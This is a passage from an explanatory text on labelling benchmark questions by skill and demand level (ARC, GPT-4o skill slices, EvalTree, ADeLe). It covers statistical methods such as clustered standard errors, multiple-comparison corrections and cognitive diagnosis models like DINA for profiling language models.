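| Question logic | The question makes sense only with its answer options | Which of these isn't made from something that grows? |
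| Linguistic matching | Matching the question to a sentence that answers it | What is a mineral? |
| Explanation | Drawing a conclusion from a single fact | Why can steam cook food? |
| Multihop reasoning | Combining at least two facts | Which property of a mineral is visible? |
| Hypothetical | Applying general facts to an imagined case | What if the Sun were larger? |
| Comparison | Comparing things in some respect | What does a red star have more of than the Sun? |
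| Algebraic | Calculating | What is the resistance of this device? |
| Physical model | Picturing a physical situation | Where is a sidewalk hottest? |
| Analogy | Using an explicit likeness | Which body system works like messengers in a cell? |

Ten annotators from the University of Massachusetts and IBM labelled 192 questions from ARC's Challenge Set, with at least three annotators for each question. They could choose several labels for a question and rank them by importance. Each question received an average of 1.42 knowledge labels and 1.7 reasoning labels.

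Boratko and colleagues combined the annotators' lists using a voting method called the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that needs the fewest swaps in total to match each annotator's list. The method always produces a top label, even when people disagree widely, and these annotators agreed much less about reasoning than about knowledge.

Questions are hard to label partly because the reasoning they require depends on what information the person answering has. For example, one question asks how giant redwood trees change energy, and the answer is that they turn solar energy into chemical energy. This could correctly be labelled as either matching or multihop reasoning, because someone who finds a sentence saying that trees do this only has to match it to the question, while someone who finds a sentence about plants also needs the fact that trees are plants.

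Boratko and colleagues tried to address this problem by telling the annotators what to assume. They were to assume an ideal source of information when labelling knowledge, and a competent student with access to Wikipedia when labelling reasoning. They could also search a collection of 14 million science sentences to see what a program would be likely to find. These instructions make the labels more consistent, but they also tie them to an imagined student, while a language model that has memorized the answer doesn't need to reason.

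Hand labelling is slow, and the 192 labelled questions are only about 2.5% of ARC. The number of questions per label is also uneven, because nobody planned the questions around the labels. Question logic was the top reasoning label for 63 questions, but analogy was the top label for only one, so a model's score on analogy could only be 0% or 100%.

### A language model labels existing questions

A language model can label tens of thousands of questions, including ones that most people couldn't answer. Moayeri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce their skill labels. They asked it to solve each question in steps that used one skill each, and to name the skill after every step. They didn't give it a list of skills to choose from.

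GPT-4o gave each skill several names, from broad to narrow. For one step in a question about musical notation, the names were "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". A narrower name is more informative, but fewer questions share it, so its score is less reliable. Keeping all the names lets researchers choose the level of detail later.

The solutions contained 202,000 steps, an average of between four and five per item, and each step had three or four skill names. When Moayeri and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to list the skills an item needed, it produced fewer labels, and they varied less in their level of detail.

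When GPT-4o chose its own wording, it used 128,000 different labels, and only 278 of them appeared on at least 100 items, enough to form a usable slice. Some labels were different names for the same skill, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation". The researchers converted the labels into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and merged those that were nearly identical. This raised the number of usable slices to 332, because some skills reached 100 items only when their different names were combined. Pooling the benchmarks also produced 51% more slices than treating each one separately.

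GPT-4o sometimes got the solution wrong, but a wrong solution can still contain the right kind of steps. In the musical example, it misread the notes but named the right skills. Moayeri and colleagues also had other models check a sample, and those models judged most of the labels relevant. But a solution shows only one way to solve a problem. A model that solves it another way, as is possible with the redwood question, may use other skills.

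*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) organizes such labels into a tree. A language model writes a short description of the capability that each question requires. The system converts these descriptions into numbers, groups questions with similar descriptions, and repeatedly splits the groups into smaller ones. A language model then describes each group, starting from the bottom of the tree, by summarizing the descriptions below it. Capabilities become narrower further down the tree, so a researcher can start with a broad group and move down to see which part of it a model performs poorly on.

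The groups depend on how similar the descriptions sound, which doesn't always match how similar the questions are to solve. They also depend on which questions are in the benchmark, so the same capability may have a different place or name in another benchmark's tree.

A researcher can avoid that problem by giving the model a fixed list. Kalbaliyev and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Evaluation of Language Models with Skill Dimensions*, labelled 1,007 questions about fairy tales in four ways:

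| Dimension | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Element | Character, event or setting |
| Scope | Local (one sentence is enough) or global (several sentences) |
| Knowledge | Explicit (stated in the text) or implicit |
| Answering | Extractive (the answer's words are there already) or generative |

Every question gets exactly one label from each row. GPT-4o chose the first three labels using written instructions and gave a short explanation for each choice. Its choices matched existing human labels 98% of the time for element, 91.5% for scope and 82.7% for knowledge. This comparison used questions from other sets or from other parts of the same set.

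A simple rule supplied the last label. It reduces words to their basic forms, so that "went" becomes "go". An answer then counts as extractive if all its words appear in the passage or the question. For example, "Did Anne wash the cups before or after she moved the milk?" has an extractive answer, because "after" appears in the question. The rule always gives the same result for the same input, but it doesn't test whether anyone could find the answer by copying from the passage.

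The wording of the instructions also affected the labels. GPT-4o confused "explicit" and "implicit" when Kalbaliyev and Sirts defined both, so they defined only "implicit". They point out that this label depends on what the annotator, here a language model, treats as common sense.

### How the lists differ

| Label set | Source of the list | Labels in the list | Labels on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
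| bAbI | Researchers' ideas of what a reader must be able to do | 20 | 1 |
| QuAIL | Trials of what people could ask in four genres | 9 | 1 |
| FLAME | Textbook chapters and Bloom's taxonomy | 71 competencies and 4 levels | 1 of each |
| Reading skills | Linguistics and psychology | 13 | As many as apply |
| ARC types | Earlier work on school science tests | 7 for knowledge, 9 for reasoning | About 3 |
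| Skill slices | GPT-4o's own words | 128,000 | About 15 |
| EvalTree | A model's own words, grouped by similarity | Depends on the benchmark | 1 at each level of the tree |
| Fairy tales | Research on how people understand stories | 9, in four dimensions | 4 |

A list of competencies from psychology or education lets researchers relate a model's results to what they already know about people, but its categories may not suit a language model. A list that a model writes in its own words can include skills that nobody thought of in advance. However, it has no definitions, so other researchers can't easily check whether a label is correct.

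The number of labels on each question affects how to read the scores. A wrong answer can lower the score for every skill the question is labelled with, so missing a question with 15 labels can lower up to 15 scores, even if the model failed at only one step. If a model is bad at arithmetic, its scores can fall on every skill that tends to appear in the same questions as arithmetic.

The choice of list also determines which weaknesses a benchmark can show. The question about where Sally thinks the milk is would go under beliefs in QuAIL, which has a type for them. The 13 reading skills don't include beliefs, so an annotator would probably choose coreference resolution, for "she", and spatiotemporal relation. On the fairy-tale list, the label would probably be "setting", because the instructions that Kalbaliyev and Sirts gave to GPT-4o use "where" as an example of a question about setting.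 If GPT-4o could use its own words, it might call the skill "perspective taking". A model that couldn't track beliefs would therefore get a low score for beliefs on QuAIL's list, but on the fairy-tale list it would seem to have trouble with places.

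## Can a label say how much of a competency a question demands?

Most of the labels described so far record only whether a question requires a competency. A yes-or-no label for logical reasoning fits both a question about which day follows Monday and a puzzle about ordering the recording of seven albums under five conditions. A model's score on logical reasoning therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

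Suppose model E scores 70% on a logic test with mostly easy questions, and model F scores 50% on another logic test with mostly hard ones. F may still be better at logic, since E might score only 20% on the hard test and F might score 95% on the easy one. The same problem arises when we compare one model's scores on different competencies, as it did with TriAN's scores on facts and beliefs.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose labels that record how much of each competency a question demands, on a scale that starts at 0. They call their set of labelled questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They use a model's answers to calculate an ability score for each competency, which is the demand level at which the model should get half the questions right.

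Nature published a revised version of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* in April 2026. The paper's supplement compares three sets of questions that supposedly all test mathematical reasoning: GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and the easier and harder sets of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style benchmark. One small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek got almost everything right on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier olympiad set and 13.3% on the harder one. On ADeLe's scales, GSM8K is near the bottom for reasoning, the easier olympiad set is mostly around level 3, and more of the harder set is at level 4. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers have used such benchmarks to claim both that language models can reason and that they can't, when it is more useful to ask how much reasoning they can do.

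### Eighteen scales

Each scale has a rubric that defines the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and usually gives three examples of each. Eleven of the 18 rubrics cover cognitive competencies such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge.

The other two cover what Zhou and colleagues call "extraneous" demands, which make a question harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared on the internet or in textbooks, since a model may remember the answer to a familiar question. Volume is how long a competent person would need to read and complete the task. An exercise with ten simple sums demands no more quantitative reasoning than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

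Another label, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage chance that a guess is wrong. A question with four options has an unguessability of 75.

Here is a summary of the rubric for mind modelling, the competency that covers tracking beliefs:

| Level | What the task demands | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No thought about other people | Solving a sudoku alone |
| 1 | Noticing or copying other people | Following someone's gaze to find lost keys |
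| 2 | Linking behavior to an obvious cause | Seeing from a wrinkled nose that someone dislikes a smell |
| 3 | Attributing a belief, wish or feeling | Realizing that someone who keeps checking their watch wants to leave |
| 4 | Reasoning explicitly about what someone thinks | Predicting that Sally will look for her marble where she left it |
| 5+ | Combining the beliefs and motives of several people | Following the plot of a romance novel |

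The question about where Sally thinks the milk is would therefore probably get a 4 for mind modelling and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Four of the five knowledge scales follow the school system instead, from elementary school at level 1 through middle school, high school and undergraduate study to graduate study at level 5. The fifth scale covers everyday knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues started the cognitive scales from an existing list that draws on human psychology, animal research and AI. They wanted competencies that make sense for both people and machines, and they consider some standard human traits, such as working memory and processing speed, uninformative about AI systems. They ended the scales at 5 because people and language models have difficulty distinguishing more than about five levels with a single rubric.

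They also wanted a 4 on one scale to be comparable to a 4 on another. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based these proportions on education statistics and then extended them to the other scales.

Some of the examples don't fit the rule. Predicting where Sally will look is rated level 4, but most five-year-olds can do it. Level 4 of everyday knowledge includes mortgages and leases, which far more than one in 1,000 adults understand. A 4 for mind modelling is therefore probably much less demanding than a 4 for natural science, and a model's ability scores on the two scales are less comparable than Zhou and colleagues intended. This doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same scale.

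### Rating 16,108 questions

Zhou and colleagues assembled their full set of questions, which they call the battery, mainly by searching the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences for papers with "bench" in the title. They accepted a benchmark only if models of GPT-4's level scored below 75% on it and a language model could check the answers. Multiple-choice questions needed at least four options. This left 20 benchmarks with 63 tasks, including law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, medical calculations and puzzles about people who always lie.

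Zhou and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each task, 21,996 in all, and removed those that looked faulty. GPT-4o flagged questions that were subjective, ambiguous or had wrong accepted answers. This check was imperfect. When a researcher reviewed 50 accepted answers that GPT-4o had rated as surely wrong, the researcher agreed with the rating for 32% of them, disagreed for 6% and was unsure about the rest. Zhou and colleagues also dropped questions when two language models disagreed about whether an answer was correct. The final battery has 16,108 questions.

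GPT-4o also assigned the demand levels. For each rating, it received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. With 18 rubrics, this came to 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating everything by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. On a sample, GPT-4o's levels were close to the levels a group of five people agreed on.

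The table shows the levels of three questions. The first is about a population, the second about a Baron Todd, and the third about a 58-year-old male patient.

| Group | Scale | Population | Baron Todd | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scanning | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cognitive | Understanding language | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cognitive | Expressing ideas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cognitive | Forming concepts and analogies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
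| Cognitive | Finding the relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cognitive | Critical thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cognitive | Knowing what one knows | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cognitive | Mind modelling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cognitive | Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cognitive | Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cognitive | Spatial and physical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences and professions | 0 | 0 | 5 |
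| Knowledge | Everyday knowledge | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | Formal sciences, such as mathematics | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge | Natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge | Social sciences and humanities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extraneous | Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Extraneous | Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The levels show that the patient question requires very little expression and a great deal of professional knowledge, whereas yes-or-no labels would show only that it requires both.

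### From demand levels to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues score a model on each scale using only the questions that have no higher level on any other scale. A question at level 3 for natural science, for example, counts towards the natural science score only if its other 17 levels are all 3 or lower.

All three questions in the table are at level 2 for finding the relevant information. Only the population question counts towards the score for that competency, because none of its levels is above 2, while the other two questions have highest levels of 3 and 5. If a model got the patient question wrong, it would more likely be because it lacked medical knowledge than because it had trouble finding the relevant information.

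A question can count towards several scores. The Baron Todd question's highest demand level is 3, and it reaches that level for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, so it counts towards all three scores.

A stricter rule would keep only "pure" questions, which demand just one thing, but the battery has very few of these. Another approach would measure success for every combination of levels, but 18 scales of six levels each give about 100 trillion combinations.

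The next step is to calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from left to right:

> chance of a correct answer at level *l* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*l* − *a*)))

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, *k* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *a* sets its position. When *l* equals *a*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *a* is the ability score. If *a* were 4.3 and *k* were 1, the model would have a 79% chance at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

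Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with the natural science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. The filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The fitted curve crosses 50% at level 4.3. The model should do better than 50% on easier questions, though it may still miss some, and worse than 50% on harder ones.

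The fit gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 questions, so the 2,366 questions at level 4 don't outweigh the 699 at level 5. The curve also has to pass close to an invented point, a success rate of zero at level 20, which has as much weight as all the real data together. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that any current model would fail at that level.

Strictly speaking, the published ability score is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. This is almost the same as the 50% point when the model gets nearly everything right at level 0. In the example with *a* at 4.3 and *k* at 1, the area is 4.31. For a very weak model, whose curve is already below 50% at level 0, the 50% point is negative but the area is still positive.

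### Adding harder questions

Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the 3,785 natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy would fall below 40% if each of the 699 level-5 questions appeared 500 times. This repetition would raise level 5's share of the questions from 18% to 99%.

The ability score would still be 4.3. The model would get the same share of level-5 questions right as before, so neither the points on the graph nor the curve would move. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat ability as a property of the model alone, whereas accuracy also depends on the particular test.

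They also made a shorter battery by removing most of the questions whose demand levels closely matched those of many others. The remaining 6,179 questions gave nearly the same ability scores. This result is only weak evidence for the claim, because the shorter battery had a similar mix of levels to the original.

Copies of the same questions are also an easy case. New level-5 questions leave the score unchanged only if the model finds them as hard, on average, as the old ones. They might well be harder, because the top label, 5+, has no upper limit. Format matters too, because a model that guesses will get a quarter of four-option questions right, even if they have the same demand levels as open versions. Unguessability records this difference, but the ability score isn't adjusted for it, so adding multiple-choice questions could raise a model's score.

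The method needs the answers of only one model, unlike item response theory, the usual way to put questions and test-takers on a common scale in educational testing. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from a table of who got what right, so all the estimates can change if the group of test-takers changes. That is a minor problem with schoolchildren, because one year's pupils are much like the next year's, but new language models can be very different from those of a year ago. ADeLe takes difficulty from its rubrics, so adding a new model doesn't change the old models' scores.

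### Scores above 5

Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, meaning that scores don't bunch together at the top as models improve. The published study's conclusion, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, lists saturation among the problems the method addresses.

The demand scale has no upper limit in principle, so a question could be labelled 7 or 70, whereas a percentage can't go above 100. But the first battery has no question labelled above 5. If a model got every question right, we could tell that its ability is well above 5, but not whether it is 8 or 12.

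Some of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested have ability scores above 5. These scores are extrapolations, because the curve crosses 50% at a level where the model was not asked any questions. The extrapolation is least certain for the strongest models. If a model gets 90% right at level 2 and 85% at level 5, a logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about level 16 and is still at 36% at level 20. The invented point at level 20 has a value near zero, which makes the fitted curve fall sooner and lowers the ability score, so the score for such a model depends heavily on an assumption.

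OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, answered 84% of the battery correctly, and much stronger models have appeared since. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has too few extremely difficult questions for the best models, and they propose adding levels 6 and above. They expect this to change weaker models' scores very little, because those models would fail nearly all the new questions. Scores above 5 are currently extrapolated, and the new questions would be the first direct test of them.

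Some scales also have too few questions below the top of the scale. Only 343 questions count towards mind modelling, and only 13 of those are at level 5. Any estimate of a model's ability to track complicated beliefs is therefore based on very little evidence, even if the model scores below 5.

### Questions with several high demands

The filter removes questions on which another demand is higher than the one being scored. It keeps questions on which another demand is equal or slightly lower, and that demand can also cause a wrong answer.

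If each question counts only towards the competency it demands most, a model's weakness in one competency can lower its score for another. Suppose 40 of 100 questions at level 4 for logical reasoning also demand natural science at level 3. A model that is excellent at logic but knows almost no science gets those 40 wrong and the other 60 right. Its success rate at level 4 for logic is then 60%, although it made no logical mistakes. The 40 wrong answers don't affect its natural science score, because those questions demand a higher level of logic than of science.

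The method also treats questions with one high demand like questions with many. A question at level 5 for logic and no higher than 2 on anything else counts as one level-5 logic question, and so does a question at level 5 on all 18 scales, though the second is surely harder. If a model had an 80% chance of meeting each of three separate demands, it would meet all three only 51% of the time. The same model could therefore get a lower logic score from a battery in which high demands tend to occur together than from one in which they tend to occur alone. That weakens the claim that the ability score is independent of the test.

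Zhou and colleagues concede part of this in their supplement, where they say that the filter makes the results depend on which demands occur together in the battery, and that the fit may be poor when questions are far from pure.

A third problem is that one competency can sometimes substitute for another. Working out the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes some quantitative reasoning, but a model that has often seen the answer, 5,050, can recall it instead. The rubrics give the question the same level for quantitative reasoning in both cases. Atypicality is supposed to deal with memorized questions, but the ability score's filter removes a question when its atypicality is higher than the level being scored, so it discards some unfamiliar questions and keeps all the familiar ones.

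A more complex statistical model could estimate all 18 abilities together and account for how they combine. It would have to specify when strength in one competency makes up for weakness in another, which probably differs from question to question. Zhou and colleagues preferred a simple curve for each scale that anyone can inspect. To predict a language model's answer to a particular question, they usually train a separate program that uses all the demand levels at once.

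Questions that each demand mainly one competency would reduce the first two problems without a more complex model. They are hard to write because a question that demands a lot of reasoning usually also demands knowledge, takes a long time or is unusual. Zhou and colleagues found only a few questions in the battery that were at level 4 or 5 for reasoning and low on everything else.

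## How are labelled answers turned into a profile of a model?

The simplest profile lists slice accuracies, the model's share of correct answers on each slice. Unlike ADeLe's ability scores, it works with yes-or-no labels, the only kind most benchmarks have.

Slice accuracies have the two weaknesses described earlier. When researchers compare many small slices, some large gaps appear by chance. A wrong answer also counts against every competency on the item's label.

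### How precise is a slice score?

A researcher who reports a score of 70% on counting usually wants to say something about counting questions in general, not only about the 100 in the slice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from an imagined, endless supply of similar questions. The model's score on the whole supply would be its true rate, and the standard error of its score on the sample is:

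> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For a score of 70% on 100 items, the formula gives the 4.6 points mentioned earlier. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true rate about 95% of the time. In this example, the interval runs from 61% to 79%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not, because a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. Miller therefore recommends a "clustered" standard error, which accounts for how similar the scores within each passage are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula, so DROP's questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

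Clustering matters less for a slice with only a few questions per passage. QuAIL has about 18 questions per passage but only about two of each type, so the simple formula is probably less accurate for QuAIL's total score than for its score on belief questions.

Some of the error arises because the model may answer the same question differently from run to run. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this error. Miller calculates that repeated answers can cut the standard error by at most about 42% in an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The rest of the error comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

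Published standard errors often leave out some of these sources. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models each score about 70% on separate sets of 100 counting items. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. The gap between them has a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.6²), or 6.5 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

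The gap is more precise if both models answer the same items. If the set happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the gap changes much less. Miller gives this formula:

> standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' results on individual items. r is 0 if one model's result on an item doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if both models get exactly the same items right.

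Only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. The table shows how many of these to expect when both models have a true rate of 70% on 100 items.

| Correlation | Items that one model gets right and the other wrong | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 6.5 points |
| 0.5 | 21 | 4.6 points |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2.9 points |

When two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, testing both on the same items compares them as precisely as testing them on twice as many separate items. This needs no extra testing, but it requires each model's result on every item. Someone who has only the published percentages can't calculate the correlation and has to assume the larger error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

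Even so, 100 items are too few to detect small differences. If one model were truly 5 points better, a slice would need about 660 shared items to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant gap, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores on those items. If the models answered different items, each would need about 1,320.

### The largest of many gaps

These standard errors apply to a slice chosen before the results were known, and are too small for one chosen because its gap was large.

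Moayeri and colleagues' labels produced 278 slices of at least 100 items. Suppose that 278 non-overlapping slices have exactly 100 items each, and that two models have a true accuracy of 70% on every slice. Any gap between their scores is then due to chance. The largest of 278 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the models' results are uncorrelated, each model's largest lead over the other will therefore average between 18 and 19 points. If the results correlate at 0.5, it will still average about 13 points.

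Someone who saw only those two slices might conclude that one model was much better at counting and the other at negation, even though the models were equally good at everything. This is a reason to be cautious about the largest gaps that Moayeri and colleagues picked out, but many of their slices have far more than 100 items.

Real slices also overlap, because most items have several labels. If two slices share 80 of their 100 items, a lucky run on those 80 raises the score on both. Overlap therefore leaves fewer independent chances for a large gap to appear, but even with only 50 independent slices, the largest lead would still average about 15 points for uncorrelated models. Overlap can also make luck look like a pattern. A model that does well by chance on a batch of legal questions may seem strong at "legal reasoning", "statutory interpretation" and "applying precedent", and the same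 lucky answers can be mistaken for three separate pieces of evidence.

The most direct way to check whether a gap is luck is to measure it again on new items. Researchers can divide each slice in half, look for large gaps in one half and measure them again in the other. Gaps that were pure luck will average zero the second time. But halving a slice of 100 items leaves only 50, which raises the standard error of the gap from 4.6 to 6.5 points at a correlation of 0.5.

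Researchers can instead keep all the items and demand stronger evidence. With the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of 278 slices would show a "significant" gap between two equally good models. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. Here a gap would have to reach about 24 points for uncorrelated models, or 17 at a correlation of 0.5. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that offers two less strict methods:

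- Holm's method starts with the strongest result and relaxes the threshold slightly after each one that passes. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share, for example to 5% of all the gaps it accepts. It suits a search for promising leads that someone will check later.

The library applies the correction to every comparison between models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. This matters because the number of comparisons grows quickly. Six models form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on 278 slices makes 4,170 comparisons.

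Shrinkage is a way to estimate the size of a gap, rather than to decide whether it is real. It moves each gap towards the average gap, and moves it further when the data are noisy:

> shrunken gap = average gap + (true variance / (true variance + error variance)) × (observed gap − average gap)

Suppose the gaps across all slices average zero and have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which gives a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 46. If the standard error is 4.6 points, luck accounts for 21 of that variance and real differences account for the other 25. The formula then multiplies each gap by 25/46, or 0.54, so an observed lead of 13 points becomes 7. If luck explained all the variation, every gap would shrink to zero.

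### Questions with several labels

Questions that need several competencies pose a problem that more data would not solve, unlike the problems described so far. For example, a test of 100 items might have 40 that need only counting, 20 that need only negation (understanding "not" and similar words), and 40 that need both, such as "How many of the boxes do not contain a key?"

Suppose a model never makes a mistake with negation but gets counting right only half the time.

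| What the items need | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only | 40 | 20 |
| Negation only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 40 | 20 |

The negation slice includes the last two rows, so the model's negation score is 67% (40 of 60 right). All 20 mistakes are counting mistakes. A developer who saw the score might spend months improving the model's handling of "not", with no effect on these questions.

A simple remedy is to score negation only on the 20 items that require no other competency, where the model gets 100%, but this discards two thirds of the slice. With only 20 items, a model with a true rate of 86% would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. Some competencies also rarely occur alone.

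### Cognitive diagnosis

Teachers have the same problem when a pupil gets a question about subtracting fractions wrong, because the trouble may be with fractions or with subtraction. Educational researchers developed a family of methods called cognitive diagnosis, which use the whole pattern of a person's answers to infer which competencies they have.

These methods start with a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each competency. It contains a 1 where the item needs the competency and a 0 where it doesn't. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the idea to work by the psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka in 1983. The Q-matrix for our test has three kinds of row:

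| Items | Counting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 to 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 61 to 100 | 1 | 1 |

The best-known way to use the table is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a test-taker either has a competency or lacks it, and needs all the competencies marked for an item. The formula is:

> chance of a correct answer = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

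The symbol η (eta) is 1 if the test-taker has every competency the item needs, and 0 otherwise. When η is 1, the chance of a correct answer is 1 − s, where s is the slip rate, the chance of getting the item wrong despite having those competencies. When η is 0, the chance of a correct answer is g, the guess rate. Each item has its own slip and guess rates, which researchers usually estimate from the answers of many test-takers.

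Suppose every item in our test has a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 20%. There are four possible profiles, and each predicts a different number of correct answers:

| Profile | Counting only (40) | Negation only (20) | Both (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has both | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Has only counting | 36 | 4 | 8 |
| Has only negation | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Has neither | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| *Actual result* | *20* | *20* | *20* |

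The method picks the profile that makes the model's actual answers most likely, which here is "has only negation". The model therefore no longer gets a poor mark for negation.

But the fit is poor, because this profile predicts 8 correct answers and the model got 20. DINA cannot represent a model that can count half the time. With these slip and guess rates, it would classify a model with 57% on the counting questions as lacking the competency and a model with 59% as having it. The method can also assign far too much certainty to a profile. In our example, the answers are about ten billion times as likely under the chosen profile as under the next best, although neither describes the model well.

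DINA's advantage over slice accuracy depends on the test. In *A Comparison of Student Skill Knowledge Estimates*, Ayers, Nugent and Dean simulated students whose answers followed the DINA formula. They grouped the students by estimated skills and scored how well these groups matched the true ones, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. On a balanced test with three skills and 30 questions, slice accuracy scored 0.94 and DINA 0.98. When every question needed several skills, neither scored above 0.53, because it was impossible to tell which missing skill had caused a wrong answer. With either method, a benchmark therefore needs some questions that test only one competency.

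Ayers and colleagues found that slice accuracy performed roughly as well as DINA on a balanced test with three skills. With five skills and 68 questions, the best results were 0.66 for slice accuracy and 0.95 for DINA, which does not support their conclusion that slice accuracy performs as well as DINA.

### Can one competency make up for another?

Multidimensional item response theory measures each competency as a level rather than as something a test-taker has or lacks. Its most common formula is:

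> chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₖθₖ + d))

Here θ₁ is the test-taker's level on the first competency, and a₁ is how much the item depends on that competency. Wherever the Q-matrix has a 0, the matching a is also 0. The last term, d, is higher for easier items. Hasan, Deng and colleagues (2022) used a neural network to estimate a model of this kind in *Effect of Q-matrix Misspecification on Variational Autoencoders (VAE)*.

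Because the formula adds the levels together, a high level on one competency can make up for a low level on another. That is wrong for our example, since being good at negation doesn't help a model count boxes. Suppose every a is 1, every d is 0, and the model has a level of 0 for counting and 4 for negation. The formula rightly gives it a 50% chance on questions that need only counting and 98% on questions that need only negation. But on questions that need both, the levels add up to 4, so the formula predicts 98% there too.

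Another version calculates a separate chance for each competency and multiplies them:

> chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − b₁)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₂ − b₂)) × …

Each b measures how much of a competency the question demands. If every b is 0, the model's chance of correctly answering a question that needs both competencies is 0.50 × 0.98, or 49%.

| Items | Actual correct | DINA | Adding levels | Multiplying chances |
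|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only (40) | 20 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Negation only (20) | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Both (40) | 20 | 8 | 39 | 20 |

The additive formula could fit the last row with a d of −4 for those 40 items, which would make them very hard. But a model with a level of 0 on both competencies would then have a 2% chance of answering each one correctly, whereas multiplying gives 25%.

The additive formula makes sense when there are several ways to reach an answer. A model that is poor at arithmetic can still give the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 if it remembers the total. DINO, a variant of DINA, takes this idea to the extreme and assumes that any one of the marked competencies is enough.

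A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question. Oka and Okada (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts*, describe a general model that includes DINA and DINO as special cases. It estimates a separate chance of a correct answer for each combination of the required competencies a test-taker might have, so an item that needs three competencies has eight chances to estimate, compared with two in DINA. This flexibility reduces accuracy when data are scarce. In simulations of small school classes with 20 good questions and a correct Q-matrix, the general model got a pupil's whole profile right 74% of the time, compared with 86% for DINA.

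### What a wrong Q-matrix does

All these methods treat the Q-matrix as correct. Suppose an annotator overlooks the counting in the 40 mixed questions and marks them only for negation. The test then seems to have 60 questions that need only negation. The model gets 40 of them right, so its score for negation is again a misleading 67%.

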